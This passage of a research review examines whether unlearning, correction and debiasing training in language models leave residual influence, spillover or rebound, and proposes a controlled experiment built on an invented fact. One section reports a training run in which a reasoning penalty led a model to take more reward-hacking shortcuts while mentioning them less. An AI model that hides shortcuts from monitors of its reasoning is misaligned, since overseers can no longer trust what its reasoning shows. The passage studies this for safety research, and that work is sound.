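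They also tried to show that entanglement is the cause by rewriting questions to name more or fewer people and things. After the first method, adding names raised the share of correct answers from 11% to 69%. But naming the bill or the character also adds clues to the question, so the increase may have little to do with the network. Other results fit the theory poorly. After gradient ascent, high-scoring questions should have had fewer correct answers than low-scoring ones. But among the questions chosen for rewriting, 37% of answers to high-scoring questions were correct before the rewriting, compared with 13% for low-scoring ones.

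A statistical model used entanglement and other information to predict which answers would be correct. Given one correct and one incorrect answer, it rated the correct one as more likely to be correct about 83% of the time. The other information included which unlearning method a model had received, if any, so entanglement accounts for only part of this success. In the Enron study, Chen and colleagues found that unlearning some records also suppressed others. They could not predict which ones from who had emailed whom (r = −0.05), but they could from how similarly training on the two records would change the parameters (r = 0.73).

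After unlearning with gradient ascent, the model was more likely to invent answers to the most entangled questions. A developer who uses this method to correct a false belief therefore risks introducing new errors. The invented answers don't repeat the removed fact, so they count as spillover rather than a rebound.

### Harmless training that restores forgotten facts

A removed fact can return after the model is trained on harmless text that never mentions it. Researchers call this benign relearning. A developer could cause it by accident while adapting a model to a new task.

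*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in the main evidence for the usual explanation of relearning, that a model best recovers forgotten knowledge from text on a related topic. The text on the closest topic came in larger sets, so models trained on it for longer. When every model trained for the same number of steps and its highest recovery along the way was recorded, most of the advantage disappeared. For models that had unlearned Harry Potter, meaningless Latin filler restored about as much knowledge as text about the characters.

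They then compared topic with sentence form, using invented authors whose full names a model had learned and then been made to forget. One set of later training text contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other contained questions about different authors' full names, in the same form as the forgotten questions.

Text with the same form consistently restored more of the forgotten names. In one case, it brought names back quickly while text about the same authors restored none, even though that text contained their names.

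The forgotten answers all began with nearly the same words, "The full name of the author is", followed by different names. As unlearning went on, the repeated words became less probable relative to the names. Later training on questions of the same form brought the answers back by restoring the opening words, after which the model produced the name.

Yoon and colleagues largely prevented this by rewording the questions to be forgotten in many ways before unlearning, so that the versions had only the names in common. After enough unlearning, the names no longer came back, and the model kept more of what it was supposed to remember.

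The return of the names is reversion. It shows that a trace of them remained, because nobody could guess an invented author's full name from questions about other people. It doesn't show that the model recalled the names better than it did before unlearning. Relearning speed has the same limit. A model that relearns a fact faster than a model never trained on it must have kept something, but showing that unlearning strengthened the fact would require a comparison with a model that learned it and never unlearned it.

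### The elasticity theory

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a general reason why trained-in behaviour reverts. Their argument starts from the fact that a program that predicts text can also compress it. A token that the model gives a probability of 1 in 8 takes 3 bits to store, and one with a probability of 1 in 2 takes 1 bit. Training a model to predict its data is therefore equivalent to training it to compress that data.

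A model with limited room has to compromise between datasets, and it saves the most space by compressing the largest one well. Pretraining uses vastly more text than later training for safety or helpfulness. Ji and colleagues proved, for an idealised model, that when a small third dataset disturbs this compromise, the loss of fit to each of the other two is inversely proportional to its size:

size of dataset × change in fit ≈ the same for both datasets.

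If pretraining used a million times as much text as safety training, the disturbance would worsen the model's fit to the safety data about a million times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The paper compares this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further.

The proof assumes that the model learns all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them one after another. It also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which the researchers list as its main theoretical limitation.

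Their first experiment tested whether it is easier to train a model back toward an earlier version of itself than forward toward a later one. They saved three versions of a model during finetuning, then trained later versions on the answers of earlier ones and vice versa. Going back gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though sometimes by very little (0.1719 compared with 0.1721 in one case). The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so it may have been lower because the earlier versions wrote more predictable text.

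The second experiment is more relevant to rebounds. They trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, either writing positive film reviews or answering safely, and then on up to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models that had seen more examples of the desired behaviour were better at it to begin with, but lost it faster and ended up worse at it. The effect was larger in bigger models and in those with more pretraining.

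Ji and colleagues call this rapid loss "rebound", but in this report's terms it is reversion, because it requires training in the opposite direction. The crossover is still remarkable. If more safety training leaves a model less safe after the same harmful training, the safety training has made it more vulnerable. But training on ten thousand positive film reviews may also teach a model how film reviews work, which would help it learn from negative ones. Training a model first on the same number of neutral reviews would show whether positive sentiment caused the crossover.

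Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, tested the theory with harmless training examples. They ranked 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers by how strongly each would change the model's parameters, and trained models on 3,000 from different parts of the ranking. They then measured how often harmful requests succeeded.

| Training examples | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
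|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Moderate effect on the parameters | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random choice | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Strongest effect on the parameters | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The examples with the strongest effect also left the models' outputs closer to the pretrained model's than examples with a moderate effect did, as the elasticity theory predicts. Evidence from the parameters was more direct but weaker. In parts of the last layer, the strongest examples pushed the parameters back towards their pretrained values slightly more than the moderate ones did, but in the middle layers there was no difference. Bach and colleagues call this support for the theory preliminary.

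The strongest examples also tended to require very short answers, while the models normally gave longer ones. This change of form may explain part of the damage, as it did for the invented authors. Reversion is not inevitable, since the false capitals that Tian and Rizoiu corrected in a Llama and a Gemma model did not return in later training.

If the theory is right, a misconception common in pretraining text would tend to return after correction, whereas a belief that researchers planted with a little finetuning would tend to give way to what the model learned in pretraining. Experiments with planted beliefs could then underestimate how often misconceptions from pretraining come back.

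### When removal draws attention

Unlearning can draw attention to the removed item if the model behaves oddly around it. This is an example of the Streisand effect, in which trying to hide something can make people notice it. If a model answers questions about 49 authors fluently but produces nonsense about the fiftieth, a user can guess that someone asked for information about the fiftieth to be deleted.

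Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven unlearning methods for such signs. They imagined an attacker who sees only a model's answers and scores how abnormal they look. Four methods resisted this attacker, three partly resisted and four failed. RMU and DPO were among those that failed, although both had passed the test of forgetting.

Strange answers reveal that a claim was removed, and they can be a sign that the removal went too far. They don't mean that the model believes the claim more strongly. Suppose a retrained model would say "450°F" in 3% of its answers about cakes. A model that never says it, and breaks off whenever the number comes up, is further from the retrained model than its perfect score suggests.

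A developer may also need to prove that it deleted data from a model. Tiwary and colleagues test this by averaging the difference between the log probabilities that the original and unlearned models assign to each token of an answer. A large difference for the deleted data and a small one for everything else is evidence of unlearning. Calculating the difference requires access to both models.

To hide the unlearning from outsiders, one method has the original model write the answers and rejects any to which the unlearned model assigns a much lower probability. The answers looked about as normal as a retrained model's, but they still come from the original model, with all its knowledge and mistakes. If the unlearned model had stopped saying "450°F" in direct answers but still favoured it when writing oven software, this check would accept the faulty program.

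## Does training against one bias or habit strengthen others?

Removing one belief can unintentionally change others. Warning labels on news have a similar, smaller effect on people. If a website marks only some false headlines as false, readers may assume that someone has checked the unmarked ones and found them true. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) named this the implied truth effect. In one of their experiments, about 1,600 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. Without any labels, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false headlines. When some false headlines were stamped "FALSE", people would consider sharing 16.1% of those and 36.2% of the unstamped false ones.

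The rise disappeared when some true headlines also carried a "TRUE" stamp, because people could no longer infer anything from a missing stamp. The effect was much smaller in an earlier experiment, in which more than 5,000 people judged whether headlines were accurate instead of whether they would share them. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?* (Clayton, Blair and colleagues, 2020), warnings on particular headlines didn't change belief in the unlabelled ones.

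The effect depends on readers drawing a conclusion from a missing label. A model trained to avoid gender stereotypes gets no comparable hint about religion, so the human result is a poor reason to expect spillover in models. A better reason is that a model's biases share parameters, so changing some of them to reduce one bias may affect others.

### Subtracting a stereotype

Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tried to reduce stereotypes about gender, race, religion and profession, one kind at a time, in ten open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They then measured all four kinds of stereotype in each model.

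Two of their methods find a direction in the activations that separates phrases such as "He is" and "She is", then subtract the part of the activations along that direction, either in one layer or in the last five. Another method just asks the model in the prompt to avoid stereotypes. Only BiasEdit, which trains a small network to edit the model's parameters, counts as removal training in this report's sense.

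The test, StereoSet, gives a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and three possible continuations. One is a stereotype (he doesn't speak English), one contradicts it (he went to college and is a teacher), and one is about dogs. The stereotype score S is the percentage of examples in which the model considers the stereotype more probable than its opposite, so 50 is neutral. The coherence score C is the percentage in which it prefers at least one of the relevant sentences to the irrelevant one. The main results use a combination of the two:

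combined score = C × min(S, 100 − S) / 50.

Chand and colleagues ran 160 interventions. The combined score for the targeted category improved significantly in 20.6% of them. The combined score for untargeted categories worsened significantly in 31.5% of 480 checks.

This doesn't show that reducing one bias usually increases another, because the combined score can also fall when a model becomes less coherent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an intervention lowers a model's C from 90 to 80 and its S from 60 to 57. The combined score falls from 72 to 68.8 because the model now prefers the sentence about dogs more often, even though it prefers the stereotype less often. Loss of coherence was common, especially in the smaller models. When the researchers targeted stereotypes about professions, even the combined score for professions fell by an average of 3.16 points, which they attribute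 to damage to the models' language skills.

The stereotype score alone is more informative. Chand and colleagues found many cases in which it fell for the targeted category and rose for others. But most of their methods weren't good at reducing the targeted stereotype in the first place:

| Method | Runs in which the targeted stereotype score fell |
|---|---|
| BiasEdit | 72.5% |
| Request in the prompt | 45.0% |
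| Subtraction in the last five layers | 42.5% |
| Subtraction in one layer | 35.0% |

A method that changed scores at random would lower them about half the time. Methods other than BiasEdit had hardly any success at removing bias, so there was little removal that could have had a side effect. A useful control would be to subtract a random direction of the same size. If that raised other stereotype scores just as often, the increases would come from disturbing the model in general rather than from removing a particular bias.

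Religion had both the largest increases and the largest decreases from interventions aimed at other categories. Chand and colleagues suggest that models' representations of religion are entangled with those of gender and race. They also suggest that the small sample could explain the result, which I find easier to believe because StereoSet has only 78 examples about religion, compared with 976 about race.

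 A single changed answer moves the religion score by 1.3 points, so large swings in both directions are to be expected.

### Training on gender questions

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) came closer to what developers do. They used DPO, the preference training described earlier, to reduce gender bias in Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then retested the models on gender and nine other attributes, including age, religion and disability.

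Paraschou and colleagues took their questions from a benchmark called BBQ. In one example, parents must choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the model has to say who is a good preschool teacher. The ambiguous version gives no further information, so the right answer is "Not answerable". The clear version adds that the man has more experience and the woman has many bad reviews, so he is the right answer. The researchers turned 3,847 gender questions into 7,694 pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and trained each model on them once.

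| Model | Average gain in accuracy, all questions | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 14.5% | 2.8% | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.6% | 3.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.7% | 2.9% | 5.5% |

Accuracy rose for every attribute in all three models when ambiguous and clear questions were combined. But on ambiguous questions alone, accuracy on physical appearance fell in all three models (p < 0.001 for each), and Llama's accuracy also fell on sexual orientation and disability. Five of the 27 comparisons on untargeted attributes showed significant declines, while clear questions showed 27 significant improvements.

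Even the five declines don't show that a stereotype grew stronger, because a model that names someone instead of answering "Not answerable" gets the question wrong whether it names the person the stereotype points to or the other one. As with the wrong cards in Guess the Capital, it matters which wrong answer the model gives.

The training may have just made the models more likely to name someone. Before training, they usually did worse on clear questions than on ambiguous ones, apparently because they were too cautious, and a quarter of the training pairs penalised "Not answerable". Naming someone more often would raise accuracy on clear questions and lower it on ambiguous ones. But average accuracy on ambiguous questions also rose, so this can't be the full explanation. Nobody has explained why physical appearance was the exception in all three models.

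Learning the answer format explains some of the improvement, at least in Mistral, which often failed to reply with a single letter before training. It doesn't explain why Llama and Qwen got worse on questions about physical appearance, since they gave valid answers to those questions as often after training as before.

### When other biases improve

In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the opposite kind of spillover. Their method first builds sets of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as sentences about a woman or a man who works in a hospital. Each prompt gives a set of probabilities pᵢ for the next word. Training then minimises

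loss = (1/n) Σ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄),

where p̄ is the average over the n prompts and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The loss is zero when the model predicts the same words whichever group the prompt mentions.

Lan and colleagues trained five small models this way on gender and race only, then tested them on seven other categories with CrowS-Pairs, a set of paired sentences. The score is again the percentage of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotype, with 50 as neutral. Of the 35 untargeted scores, 26 moved closer to 50 and nine moved further away. The average distance from 50 fell from 12.0 to 9.7 points. The table shows the scores for three of these categories before and after training.

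| Model | Religion | Disability | Physical appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 71 → 44 | 62 → 58 | 63 → 59 |
| ALBERT | 59 → 50 | 87 → 75 | 46 → 59 |
| TinyBERT | 31 → 33 | 57 → 48 | 48 → 49 |
| CamemBERT (French) | 65 → 63 | 62 → 77 | 58 → 64 |
| FrALBERT (French) | 72 → 65 | 42 → 48 | 40 → 58 |

Physical appearance is again the exception. Its score moved towards the stereotype in four of the five models, including FrALBERT, where the move from 40 to 58 counts as an improvement only because 58 is slightly closer to 50 than 40 is. This may be a coincidence, since the English test has only about 60 pairs on physical appearance, but given the results for Mistral, Llama and Qwen, it would be worth testing whether the effect is real.

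A score near 50 can also mean that a model now rates sentences in general as about equally likely. BERT's average on standard tests of language understanding barely changed (79.2 before and 79.1 after), so severe damage is unlikely. However, these models are old and far smaller than current chat models.

### What decides the direction

Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies measure bias. A loss of coherence lowers the combined score on StereoSet but could push a biased model's CrowS-Pairs score towards neutral. The same damage would then look like harmful spillover in one study and helpful spillover in the other.

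The training goal may matter too. Lan and colleagues train a model to make the same predictions for different groups, and this could carry over to groups it never saw in training. BiasEdit similarly trains the model to assign equal probability to a stereotype and its opposite. It produced the three most beneficial spillovers in Chand and colleagues' experiments, though in one of them coherence fell by more than 20%. DPO only rewards one listed answer over another, and the probability it takes away can shift to unintended outputs. Testing this explanation would require running these methods on the same models and scoring them with the same benchmark.

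The effect probably also depends on how closely the two biases are connected. Researchers have studied this more in simpler machine-learning systems, such as programs that predict health risks. One comparison that Paraschou and colleagues cite found that making such systems fairer on one attribute made them less fair on others in 57.5% of cases on average. Another found that the damage depended mostly on how the attributes were correlated.

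It is unclear whether any of the worsening exceeds the ordinary variation between training runs. Paraschou and colleagues' test uses only the questions on which a model's answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse. If training corrected 60 answers and spoiled 100, the statistic would be (100 − 60)² / (100 + 60) = 10, and chance would produce a value at least this large less than once in 500 times. This accounts for chance in the answers to particular questions, but doesn't measure how the results would vary if they trained the same model again with the examples in a different order. BBQ's questions also come from a much smaller number of templates, so many answers can change together, and when they do, the test overstates the certainty of the result.

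Physical appearance is the strongest case, because three models from different companies got worse on it, which is unlikely to be chance. But neutral training, such as DPO on multiple-choice geography questions, some of them unanswerable, might have had the same effect.

### Prejudice against a dialect

A bias can also remain in a form that the training didn't cover. In 2019, Gonen and Goldberg showed that methods for removing gender bias from word representations eliminated it on the measure they targeted but left much of the underlying structure, with words that had similar stereotypes still clustered together.

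*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., 2024) gives a more troubling example. Hofmann and colleagues showed models remarks in African American English or standard American English (such as "I be so happy" or "I am so happy") and asked what the speaker was like, without mentioning race. The models associated African American English with words such as "dirty" and "lazy". In imaginary murder trials where the only information about the defendant was a remark in one of the dialects, the models chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases when the remark was in African American English and 22.8% when it was in standard American English.

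When the researchers asked about Black people openly, models trained on human feedback gave much more favourable answers than earlier ones, but their prejudice against the dialect was no weaker. The gap between overt and covert prejudice therefore widened, as it can when overt prejudice falls and covert prejudice stays the same. This was evidence that the training had failed to reduce the covert prejudice, not that it had strengthened it.

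Those models are now several generations old. In 2025, Bai and colleagues tested newer ones that gave unbiased answers to direct questions, and still found stereotyped associations in indirect tasks. Sun and colleagues compared versions of Llama 3 70B with and without alignment training, and concluded in *Aligned but Blind* (2025) that the training increases implicit bias. In ambiguous contexts, the trained model often failed to represent race in its early layers. Sun and colleagues think this kept its safety training from taking effect, which let the model give stereotyped responses.

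If they are right, this is close to a rebound, since training that reduced open bias made hidden bias worse. However, alignment training also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so a model without it may produce fewer stereotyped associations partly because it is bad at the task. The aligned model needs to be compared with one that learned to follow instructions equally well from examples unrelated to bias.

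The explanation also suggests a risk in the subtraction methods that Chand and colleagues tested, because a model that can't represent race can't detect that a question involves it. Sun and colleagues instead reduced the implicit bias by strengthening the representation of race in the early layers.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misconduct. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, the kind of shortcut seen in Jose and Stastny's coding experiments, accidentally reached this written reasoning.

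Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026) quotes the main passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

The two percentages have different denominators. The 61% is a fall in how often certain words appeared, while 11.2% and 36.4% are shares of all the shortcuts taken. Neither reveals whether the model took more shortcuts. For that, the report has a third figure: features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. If this reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end:

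| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

So the model took more shortcuts and left them unmentioned more often. The number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while the number of mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. That drop is much less than 61%, perhaps because the model discussed each shortcut more briefly, or because it considered fewer shortcuts that it then didn't take.

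Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. Talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in such talk. This result isn't evidence that the penalty caused the 26% increase, because models often get better at finding shortcuts during this kind of training anyway. To call the increase a rebound, we would need to know that shortcuts grew less in the comparison run.

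The reward is enough to explain why the model mentioned its shortcuts less often. Reasoning that mentioned a shortcut lost reward, but a successful shortcut could still earn it, so training favoured reasoning that reached the same solution without mentioning the shortcut. This changes what the model writes about shortcuts, and it can happen whether the model's tendency to take them rises, falls or stays the same. If the model had taken the same number of shortcuts at both points, the unmentioned share could still have gone from 11.2% to 36.4%.

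Training can also make a model's reasoning more revealing. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that carried more information about what they then output. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing, including one trained against a monitor, and the reasoning of all three became easier to monitor. If the same training worked on Google's small model, its reasoning would probably mention shortcuts more often, and a developer who counted only those mentions might conclude that the model had started to cheat more.

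## Which groups of models would an experiment have to compare?

Several of the results so far looked like a rebound but lacked a comparison with neutral training, which could have confirmed one. The experiment proposed below would include that comparison. It would combine the matched training runs of Tian and Rizoiu with the groups that psychologists compare when they study corrections.

### An invented fact

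The experimenters would plant a belief about something that doesn't exist, such as a pottery glaze called Oskel blue. In their invented world, potters fire the glaze at 1,060°C, and the false claim is that they fire it at 1,180°C. To measure the downstream effect, the experimenters could ask the model to write a program that controls a kiln and check which temperature it sets for the glaze.

The glaze, Oskel blue, is fictional because measuring a belief's residual influence requires a model that never held the belief. A copy that isn't trained on the planted claim will never have encountered a firing temperature for Oskel blue. A claim about cakes would not work because every large model has already been trained on thousands of recipes.

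But some invented claims are better guesses than others. When Ecker and colleagues chose obscure claims for their fact-check experiments, they had 91 people rate 48 candidates. They dropped those that seemed familiar, very believable or very unbelievable, which left twelve. With a model, experimenters can keep only the pairs of temperatures to which it gives about equal probability before any training. They should also swap the temperatures in half of the models, so that 1,180°C is the true one for that half. A general preference for higher numbers would then cancel out.

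However, a fictional belief is less realistic than a real misconception. Pretraining text supports some real misconceptions and contradicts others, but it contains nothing about Oskel blue, so this belief may be unusually easy to plant and remove. Planting it with a mix of true and false statements would partly address the problem. *Layer of Truth* (2025) used such mixes with real facts, varying the false share of the training text from 10% to 100%. A mixed version would be worth including because Tian and Rizoiu's corrections consistently ruined decisions only when false statements had replaced the true ones. If the experiment works with the glaze, the experimenters could repeat it with a real misconception.

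### The seven conditions

Training has two stages, one for planting the belief and one for correcting it.

| Condition | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Never misled, uncorrected | Documents about the glaze that give no temperature | Neutral text |
| Never misled, corrected | Documents about the glaze that give no temperature | Full correction |
| Misled, stopped | Documents with the false temperature | None |
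| Misled, corrected | Documents with the false temperature | Full correction |
| Misled, neutral | Documents with the false temperature | Neutral text |
| Misled, mention | Documents with the false temperature | Text that names the false claim without affirming or denying it |
| Misled, truth only | Documents with the false temperature | The true temperature, never the false one |

A full correction denies the false claim and supplies the truth, as in "Potters fire Oskel blue at 1,060°C, not 1,180°C." It shouldn't just withdraw a reason for the claim, such as by reporting that a publisher has recalled the manual that gave 1,180°C, because the claim could still be true. Models handle this distinction badly. In the priority experiment in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, ten models gave the right answer 46.7% of the time when the candidate who lost priority was still the right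 choice, compared with 93.1% when the right choice had changed.

The first four conditions vary whether the model learned the false belief and whether it got a correction. Ecker and colleagues' second experiment shows why all four are useful. People who saw false claims followed by fact-checks scored 3.49 on the downstream measure right after reading, while those tested a week later scored 4.98. But after a week, people who had seen only the claims scored 5.51 and people who had seen neither scored about 5, so the fact-checks were still cancelling the effect of the claims.

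The remaining three conditions each rule out a different explanation for a bad result after correction.

A comparison with models trained on neutral text shows whether any further training would have had the same effect. False capitals, for example, became more common in models that nobody had corrected. The neutral text should match the correction in form and length, with sentences such as "The ferry leaves from the north pier, not the south pier." Ramnauth and Scassellati used a similar control when they compared a ban on one concept with a ban on another. On average, a model's attention to the words for a concept was hardly higher when the prompt banned that concept than when it banned a different one. Without the second ban, any difference might have come from bans in general.

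The mention condition tests whether naming the claim is enough to spread it. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on short, odd texts, one of which associated joy with the colour vermilion. After training on that text, the model also described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion. Such spreading was common when, before training, the model gave the word a probability below about 1 in 1,000 in that text, and rare otherwise. A correction that names 1,180°C could spread that number in the same way, regardless of what the correction says about it.

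A neutral mention can be hard to write. "A student asked whether potters fire Oskel blue at 1,180°C, but the bell rang before anyone answered" makes no claim about the firing temperature, yet it may suggest that someone had a reason to ask. Adding a version with the same words in random order would help. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) used a similar comparison, pairing each fabricated fact with mundane and jumbled texts that contained the same keywords.

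The truth-only condition separates the effect of learning the truth from the effect of reading the falsehood again. If the full correction does harm and the truth-only text does not, developers can avoid the harm by leaving the false claim out of their corrections.

The "misled, stopped" model is a copy saved at the end of the first stage, so it needs no extra training. Testing it shows how strongly the model held the belief before anyone tried to remove it.

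### What the results could look like

The next table gives invented results for four possible outcomes. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of kiln programs with the false temperature, and the second is the percentage with some other wrong temperature. The remaining programs are correct.

| Condition | Clean removal | Residual influence | Rebound | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
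| Never misled, uncorrected | 5 / 90 | 5 / 90 | 5 / 90 | 5 / 90 |
| Never misled, corrected | 6 / 10 | 6 / 10 | 6 / 10 | 6 / 10 |
| Misled, stopped | 34 / 62 | 34 / 62 | 34 / 62 | 34 / 62 |
| Misled, corrected | 6 / 11 | 22 / 12 | 48 / 12 | 8 / 70 |
| Misled, neutral | 38 / 58 | 38 / 58 | 38 / 58 | 38 / 58 |
| Misled, mention | 40 / 56 | 40 / 56 | 40 / 56 | 40 / 56 |
| Misled, truth only | 6 / 11 | 20 / 12 | 20 / 12 | 8 / 70 |

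The never-misled, uncorrected models are mostly wrong because they have to guess. The following differences, in percentage points, tell the outcomes apart.

| Difference | Clean removal | Residual influence | Rebound | General damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False temperature: misled, corrected − never misled, corrected | 0 | +16 | +42 | +2 |
| False temperature: misled, corrected − misled, neutral | −32 | −16 | +10 | −30 |
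| Other wrong temperatures: misled, corrected − never misled, corrected | +1 | +2 | +2 | +60 |

Only a rebound makes the corrected models use the false temperature more often than the models given neutral training. If the experimenters count only false temperatures, clean removal and general damage look almost the same, even though the damaged models get most of their programs wrong. If the never-misled models also made other errors in 70% of their programs after correction, the correction training would harm any model, as it apparently harmed Tian and Rizoiu's Llama and Gemma models.

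In this comparison, the "misled, stopped" models can't replace the models given neutral training, because neutral training alone raises the figure from 34% to 38%.

The other controls help to explain a rebound. In the invented case, the mention text leads to 40%, only two points more than neutral text, so naming the claim accounts for little of the ten-point rise. The truth-only text leads to 20%, so learning the truth doesn't cause the rise. The remaining possible causes are the denial itself and the combination of the two temperatures in one sentence. If the mention text had also led to 48%, repeating the number would have been enough to explain the rise.

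The two never-misled conditions show whether the planted belief has anything to do with it. Tian and Rizoiu's formula for the effect of correction gives

(48 − 38) − (6 − 5) = 9 points.

Here the correction made the false temperature more common almost only in models that already believed it. If it had also raised the figure from 5% to 15% in the never-misled models, the result would be zero. The rise in the misled models would still meet the definition of a rebound, but the text of the correction would be a better explanation for it than anything about the old belief. (Measuring the residual influence after truth-only training just as carefully would take an eighth condition, in which a never-misled model gets the truth-only text.)

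### Keeping everything else equal

The first stage also needs a control, because training on almost anything can make a model worse at other tasks. Tian and Rizoiu used more than 14,000 exam questions to test the general knowledge of models trained on a false capital. These models scored 4.39 percentage points lower than the original model, but only 0.31 points lower than models trained on the true capital. Models trained on a false claim about the spleen scored 8.0 points lower than the original, and only 0.2 points of that drop could be due to the falsehood. The never-misled models in the proposal are therefore trained on just as many documents about Oskel blue, written from the same templates but without a temperature.

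All the runs should have the same number of tokens, the same positions for the relevant documents, and the same learning rate schedule, which sets how strongly each step changes the parameters. Replacing one city with another can change the number of tokens, as Tian and Rizoiu note for their capitals, so matching documents one for one is not quite enough. A full correction is also longer than a bare statement of the truth, so the truth-only text needs a neutral filler sentence, like the ones Prike and colleagues used in their news reports in place of a denial. All the second-stage runs for the misled models should start from the same saved copy.

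Before that stage begins, the experimenters should check that the misled models hold the false belief and that the never-misled ones can write working kiln programs for other glazes. They should set the pass marks in advance. Tian and Rizoiu required 90% on direct questions and 80% in the game, and dropped every combination of model and fact that failed, even when some of its runs had passed. The amount and mix of the planting text should stay fixed after this check, because *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found that both affected how firmly false facts took hold.

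Experimenters should run each condition several times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. When Tian and Rizoiu trained three models on the misleading bushfire posts, claims of arson arrests appeared in 5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers. With a single run per condition, experimenters could easily mistake a difference that large for a rebound. Even an unchanged model isn't perfectly consistent. In *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), repeating 115 requests with the original settings and seed reproduced the earlier answer 107 times.

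### One fact per model, or many

Results for one invented glaze might be odd for reasons unrelated to corrections, so the experiment needs several facts. It is safest to put each fact in a separate model. With seven facts and three seeds, this requires 42 first-stage runs, half of them for never-misled models, and 126 second-stage runs. That can mean a lot of training, since Slocum and colleagues used tens of thousands of documents for each claim.

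Alternatively, each model could learn all seven facts, with a different treatment for each. In one copy, the glaze might get a full correction, an invented ferry route a truth-only text, and an invented tax law a mention. The treatments would then rotate across copies until every fact had received every treatment. Prike and colleagues rotated their news reports among readers similarly. Seven copies with three seeds each make 21 models. Each run would be longer, so computation would fall by less than the number of models does, but the facts could share the same web pages, and text about one fact could serve as neutral text for the others.

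Correcting one fact can change a model's answers about others, and this spillover makes an uncorrected fact in the same model an unreliable control. Suppose that several corrections make a model less likely to repeat anything it learned in the first stage, and that this lowers the false answers about an uncorrected fact from 38% to 28%. If false answers about the corrected fact end at 32%, they appear to have rebounded by four points compared with the uncorrected fact, although the correction actually lowered them by six points, from 38%.

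There is limited evidence on how serious this would be. Sun and colleagues trained models on 1,320 texts, one at a time. When they inserted two texts on different themes together, neither changed how far the other's keyword spread. Keywords also spread much less outside their own theme. For example, "vermilion" turned up mostly in questions about colours. Choosing seven facts from unrelated subjects should therefore reduce the problem, but may not remove it. Corrections share a form even when their subjects differ, and Yoon and colleagues found that training on sentences of the same form could bring back forgotten names.

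An experiment could sensibly use models with many facts for a first search and models with one fact for the main result. Any fact that seems to rebound in the first search needs testing again with new seeds, because the most extreme of several noisy results is usually exaggerated.

### Delay, distrust and load

Psychologists expected corrections to backfire mainly after a delay or when people distrusted them, and suppressed thoughts to return under mental load. Each of these conditions has a rough counterpart in training or testing a language model.

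Later training on unrelated text stands in for the delay in studies of people. The analogy is weak because time alone doesn't change a model. People forget details within a week, while a saved model has the same parameters a year later. The amount and content of its later training matter instead. The familiarity explanation also assumes that people remember having met a claim for longer than they remember its correction, and there is no obvious reason why a model would lose "not 1,180°C" faster than "1,180°C" during later training.

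The never-misled models need the later training too. *UNO* (2025), a study of image generators, shows why. It trained unlearned models for 50 steps on 20 images of the removed kind, and did the same with a model retrained without such images. For faces, the removed kind came back more in every unlearned model than in the retrained one, but for handwritten digits it came back less. Without the retrained model for comparison, any return of the digits could have looked like evidence of hidden knowledge.

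To represent distrust, the experiment could attribute the correction to a doubtful source. A label such as "according to an anonymous forum post" may not be enough, since Slocum and colleagues found that the apparent credibility of their documents made little difference. Giving the source a record of unreliability may work better. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), models first read statements carrying one of two tags, one for a reliable source and one for an unreliable source. In later training, they absorbed new statements more fully when these carried the reliable tag. Experimenters could build such a record with unrelated facts, then put the unreliable tag on the correction of the glaze temperature.

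The tag has to come before the correction because a language model predicts each token from the ones before it, so a source named at the end of a sentence can't affect how the model processes the beginning. Something similar happens in people, though probably for other reasons. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) had 435 people read a report about a water department that shut down after fish died. A retraction worked better from a credible journalist than from a blogger with little credibility, but only if readers learned about the source before reading the retraction. Learning about the source afterwards made no difference, even though readers still knew it when they made their judgments.

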